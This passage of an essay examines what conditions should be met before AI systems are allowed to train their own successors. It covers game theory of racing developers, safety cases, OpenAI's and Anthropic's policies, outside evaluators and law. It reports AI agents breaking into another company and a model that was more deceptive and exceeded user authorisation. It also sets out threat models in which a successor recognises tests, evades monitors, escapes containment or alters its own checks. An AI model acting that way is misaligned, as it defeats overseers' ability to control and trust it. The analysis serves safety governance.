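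The recommendation changed far more than the reasoning behind it. Yudkowsky still believed that a superhuman AI would be disastrous unless people understood how to make it safe, but he no longer expected them to understand this in time. Critics of the original plan can fairly say they predicted its failure. Goertzel had doubted that the theory was feasible, and Sotala and his co-author had expected others to build general AI first. But the plan's failure does not show that systems built without a proof are safe. The institute also faces a different difficulty, because a team can look for a theory on its own, but a halt works only if everyone capable of building the AI takes part.

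### When others may go ahead

Developers often say that they cannot wait because their rivals will not. Conitzer examines this claim with a simple game between two players, which could be companies or countries. Each decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. Going ahead is worth 1 to the player who does it and nothing to the other. It also causes an expected damage of r, which both suffer equally. If the risks add up, the damage is 2r when both go ahead. Each player's result is then as follows:

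| | The other goes ahead | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You go ahead | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| You hold back | −r | 0 |

Going ahead changes your own result by 1 − r whatever the other player does, so you do better by going ahead if r is below 1. But if both players go ahead, each ends up with 1 − 2r, which is less than the 0 they would get by both holding back if r is above 1/2. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when r is between 1/2 and 1, because each player's best choice leaves both worse off. If r is 3/4, for example, each player loses 1/2.

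When r is above 1, going ahead is bad for the player who does it, even without counting the harm to the other. A developer who believed that r was 3/2 and that risks add up could not justify going ahead by pointing to a rival, because if the rival goes ahead, the developer loses 3/2 by holding back and 2 by joining in.

The two players' risks may not add together, however. Perhaps recursive self-improvement always ends in disaster or never does, whoever starts it, and people don't know which. A second attempt then adds no danger, so the damage is r whether one player goes ahead or both do. When r is 3/2, going ahead leaves you with −1/2 whatever the other player does. Holding back leaves you with 0 if the other player also holds back and −3/2 if not. Your best choice is now to do the same as the other player, which makes this what game theorists call a stag hunt. It has two equilibria, one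 where both players hold back and one where both go ahead, and in each of them neither player can gain by changing course alone.

| Size of r | Risks add up | Risks do not add up |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Both go ahead and gain | Both go ahead and gain |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Both go ahead and lose | Both go ahead and gain |
| Above 1 | Both hold back | Either both hold back or both go ahead and lose |

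Conitzer compares the last case to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If either lights candles, the whole house could burn down. Once one neighbour lights candles, the other might as well enjoy some too. It would still be strange for both to light candles, since they could both leave them unlit. He suggests that they might do so out of habit, if they had always lit tiny candles and now only large ones were available. AI developers may likewise expect everyone to keep building because everyone kept building when the systems were less dangerous.

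He thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions. If a second attempt adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when r is between 2/3 and 1, and has two equilibria when r is between 1 and 2. When r is above 2, each player does best to hold back, whatever the other does.

When there are two equilibria, holding back requires trust in the other player, but less trust as the danger grows. If the risks are not additive and the other player goes ahead with probability p, holding back gives an expected result of −pr, while going ahead gives 1 − r. Holding back is therefore better when p is below 1 − 1/r. You need to be more than two-thirds sure that the other player will hold back when r is 3/2, but only more than 10% sure when r is 10.

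These games assume a clear decision to start, but in practice companies hand work over to AI gradually. Conitzer suggests that people could create such a decision by agreeing on a red line. He also assumes that both players agree on r, but real developers disagree widely about it. In either version, a player who puts r at 1/4 will go ahead whatever the other does. A player who puts it at 10 will not be reassured by the first player's confidence, and can prevent the attempt only by changing the first player's estimate or imposing a large enough penalty for proceeding.

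## Conditions weaker than proof

Developers who agree on a red line also have to agree on what would allow someone to cross it. In October 2026, at an event run by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group whose task was to list specific, achievable conditions for starting recursive self-improvement. One member could not imagine a reasonable list and declined to take part. The others were also sceptical, but they spent two sessions listing conditions in a spreadsheet.

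They ended up with many very different conditions. One was to reduce the vulnerabilities in computer systems first. Another was to understand deeply how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity. Somebody wanted assurance that the new AI would not launch space probes and seize most of the universe, and Conitzer does not think this was a joke.

Conitzer attributes the disagreement to the different futures members imagined. Some pictured a much stronger version of present AI, which hacks systems and proves theorems but hardly acts outside computers. Others pictured an AI that runs factories full of robots, for reasons people can still follow. In the most extreme version, the AI thinks in concepts people cannot grasp, and asking people for approval would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Better cybersecurity would help a lot against the AI that hacks systems,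 but very little against one that nobody understands. Conitzer's own condition is that people first find a coherent way to think about such questions.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

OpenAI has turned to the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety-critical industries such as aerospace and nuclear power already use safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their history there. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists three parts of a safety case: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two.

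For a lift, the claim might be that the cabin will never fall with people in it. The evidence could be strength tests on the cable and tests of the emergency brakes. The argument is that the cabin falls only if the cable and the brakes fail together, which is very unlikely. A reviewer can accept the test results and still attack the argument, for example by pointing out that the same careless mechanic services both. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds a fourth part, the scope. For example, a case for a lift carrying eight passengers does not cover one carrying 20.

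A safety case, unlike a formal proof, can contain steps that are only probable, and a person has to judge whether it is convincing because no simple program can check it. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. It still wanted a safety case to be clear and checkable, and ideally to end with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

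*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four categories. A developer can argue that a system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Inability is the simplest argument for a weak model, but it is hard to make for a system that can train its own successor, because the successor may have abilities the first system lacks.

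### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued more generally that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes safety harder to argue for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants.

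The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes evidence on alignment, containment and monitoring. For alignment, developers would check that the training tasks do not reward cheating and measure how often the model detects that it is being tested. They would also hide the model's written reasoning from the automated graders, so that training does not teach it to disguise that reasoning. To test containment, they would use versions of the model from the training run to attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models train. For monitoring, they would watch the agents live and keep transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite.

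Several senior people, including the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and each could veto the run. If staff did not acknowledge an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that carrying out the whole list would be far better than current practice but still not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries that the list relies on enumerating risks, which can leave out the one that matters. He also wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

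OpenAI has shown that bad evidence can change its plans. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model proved more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and exceeded what users had authorised, though it hoped to train other models from the same base. The evidence for going ahead is harder to judge. OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, after its own agents had searched the new defences for weaknesses and it had fixed those they found. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

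### A safety case for training a successor

Suppose system A, working in an isolated data centre, writes the code, chooses the data and runs the experiments that produce its successor, B. People approve the run at the start. If B passes its tests, it takes over A's job. The developer claims that the whole arrangement carries an acceptably low risk of catastrophe.

Part of the argument can use an assessment already under way. In November 2026 the evaluation group Apollo Research agreed to test several claims at OpenAI, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The argument for a successor also needs claims about A's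 work and about what B does next.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A did not sabotage B's training | Permanent records of A's work, with spot checks by people and other models | A produces more code than people can read |
| B's training did not reward subversion | Reviews of the tasks and the graders | A reward can have effects that nobody looked for |
| B does not attempt subversion | Hard tests, some of them disguised as real work | B may recognise the tests |
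| Monitors would notice an attempt | Planted attempts, to see how many the monitors catch | B may use methods that the testers did not think of |
| B cannot escape from the data centre | Strong models try to get out and fail | B may be better at escaping than they are |
| B will train and check its own successor at least as safely as A did | Very little so far | B may change the checks |

Some of these claims serve as backups for others. If B turns out to be willing to subvert its developers, the monitors may still catch it, and if they miss it, containment may still hold. However, all of these defences could fail together if B is capable enough to recognise the tests, fool the monitors and escape containment.

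The argument is weakest at its last claim, because the data centre cannot contain B's main product, a successor meant for use outside it. If B put a subtle fault into that successor, the fault would leave the data centre when everyone approved the successor's release. OpenAI's guidelines address part of this problem by recommending that developers be able to trace every use of a misaligned model's output, such as training data or grades, and undo the effects. This helps only after somebody has discovered the misalignment.

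Evidence about A's methods may also stop applying once B revises them. Pu and colleagues warn that changes to the improvement mechanism can invalidate earlier verification, and that a system that can modify its audits or rollback procedures can weaken all later oversight. In the studies they surveyed, tests of reused improvement methods measured capability gains more directly than they measured whether safety constraints held and people could still intervene. A developer can require a new safety case for every successor, but if AI produces and interprets more of the evidence each time, the people reviewing it become less able to check it.

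Even the subject of such a case is hard to define. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for. If the boundary is too small, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too large, the engineers have to answer for things they cannot control. If the boundary for A leaves out its successors, the case omits the main danger. If it includes them, the developer has to argue about systems that do not exist yet. Long thinks that applying safety engineering to advanced AI quickly runs into unsolved scientific problems of this kind, which researchers study as "agent foundations".

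OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal use, which includes A's work on B. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, partly fills this gap by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release.

### Limits stated as numbers

"Acceptably safe" does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed that developers be required to show that the risk is below a stated level, much as operators of nuclear plants are. The burden of proof would then fall on developers rather than critics.

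It is difficult to show that a risk is very small. Suppose the limit were a one in 100 million chance of catastrophe per year. To show this with 95% confidence from experience alone, a developer would need about 300 million years of operation without a catastrophe. Running a million copies at once would shorten that to 300 years if the copies failed independently, but identical copies do not. Even if all its training runs were alike, a company that had completed 50 of them without catastrophe could conclude only that the risk per run was probably below 6%.

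Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown without waiting for one to happen. They measure how often parts such as a cooling pump and its backup fail separately, then calculate how often they would fail together. A developer could try the same with an AI's alignment, monitoring and containment, measuring each separately and then estimating how often all three would fail together.

But the calculated risk would be far too low if a capable model could defeat all three defences at once, as with two gates that miss the same bad changes. Engineers know from long experience how often pumps fail together, but nobody has such experience with a new kind of AI. A developer would therefore have to estimate the most important number, the chance that the defences fail together, by judgement.

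A numerical limit on risk can work much like a demand for proof. If no developer can show that the risk is below the limit, nobody may go ahead until the evidence improves. People who consider the danger serious may want that, while those who think it small will regard the limit as a ban. A regulator could also limit how often smaller failures occur, such as a model getting past its sandbox. Developers can count these failures, but a low count does not show that a much more capable successor would behave the same way.

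OpenAI has proposed limiting capability instead of risk. At the end of November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it went far beyond what people can understand. The industry would raise the limits as confidence in safety techniques grew, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. To pass the first limit, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

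OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Companies can measure perplexity, whereas nobody can measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable by letting it reason for longer. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because the company calculated them with internal code.

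### Company policies and outside evaluators

Companies' safety policies already attach conditions to self-improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists self-improvement as one of three dangers OpenAI tracks, along with biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. But OpenAI can change these rules. It was rewriting the framework in August 2026 as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

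Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The company now keeps a public roadmap of safety plans and publishes a report on its overall risk every three to six months. It also separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that nothing in the new version is a commitment, because the company can change any of it at any time. Readers have to trust Anthropic's judgement, though the regular reports give them something specific to criticise.

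Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", from September 2026, proposed outside evaluators working within each company, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but pointed out that they lack the employee-level access Altman had pledged. The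 evaluators can embarrass OpenAI if its safety case is weak, but OpenAI's guidelines give the vetoes to its own executives.

Competition also limits these policies. OpenAI said that pausing its most capable models had weakened its competitive position, and that it did not know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which might let each of them hold back without falling behind the other two.

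### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Neither law requires a developer to get approval before starting a training run.

The laws also fit self-improvement poorly, because much of the danger comes before any release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets these duties, applies its systemic risk assessment process to models the company has released. The process covers internal use only "in some cases", to assess the risk that a model gets around oversight. A system that spent a year training successors inside the company might receive much less attention under these rules than a released chatbot.

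State laws require developers to report when something goes wrong but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep, as LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*. OpenAI's advice to store transcripts where nobody can alter them would help, but it is voluntary.

*The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Amodei made his own legislative proposals at the end of November. Courts may act sooner than legislators. Florida's attorney general has asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties approve its safeguards, and California sued OpenAI in November over what it described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

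### Scientific consensus and public support

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, would take the decision to develop superintelligence away from companies. It calls for a ban on development until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

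| Standard | Who must be convinced | By what evidence | Before which step | If they are not convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Its senior leaders, each with a veto | Documentation on alignment, containment and monitoring | Continuing a frontier training run | The run stops |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Its executives, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | A strong argument that the risk is acceptable | Major advances in capability | They can veto the step, but the company can change the policy |
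| OpenAI's capability limits | Not settled | Adequate safeguards, especially monitoring | Passing each limit | Not settled |
| A numerical risk limit | A regulator | A risk estimate below the limit | Whichever step the rule names | The developer may not go ahead |
| The 2025 Statement | Scientists and the public | Not specified | Developing superintelligence | The ban stays |
| California's law | Nobody, in advance | A published framework and incident reports | No approval needed | The state can seek penalties for violations |

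The Statement requires no particular kind of evidence. Scientists could base their agreement on a formal proof, a good safety case or years of experiments. Agreement among many independent experts is harder for one company to manufacture than a favourable internal review, though the experts can all be wrong. The Statement does not specify who would count as an expert or how much disagreement would be too much. Agreement would probably be hard to reach, since even the members of Conitzer's small working group, who were worried about the same danger, wanted very different things.

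Public support is a separate condition, because people could reasonably refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe. They might not want to live under one, or might distrust its owner. Altman and Brockman likewise wrote that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

A ban on superintelligence may also come too late to stop self-improvement. An AI only as good as a human researcher would not be a superintelligence, but it could start a long series of successors. A ban could stop the series in time only if people noticed that the next version would be a superintelligence.

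### Automated alignment research as a condition

Some people inside and around the leading companies would instead accept the condition that AI can do the alignment research itself. The case for this is strongest if self-improvement moves quickly, because people might then have only days to judge a system that took thousands of AI researchers to build, and only other AIs could study it fast enough. A safety case could rest on that work under Clymer and colleagues' category of arguments from credible AI advisers.

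Someone would still have to show that the advisers are credible. Developers can test an AI researcher by hiding a fault in a model and seeing whether it finds the fault, but this measures its skill only on problems that people already understand. In mathematics, a proof checker can reject a wrong answer from an untrustworthy AI, but most questions in alignment research have no such checker, so a plausible mistake could go unnoticed. Running many copies would not help much if they all made the same mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, raises this kind of objection.

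Conitzer thinks that if someone is going to start recursive self-improvement anyway, some automated alignment process is better than none. But he considers relying on it as the main safeguard a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. Even if the AI tried to keep people involved, the process might move too fast for them, or the judgements might be too complicated. He has the impression that the people most enthusiastic about automating alignment research do not feel at all ready for recursive self-improvement today.
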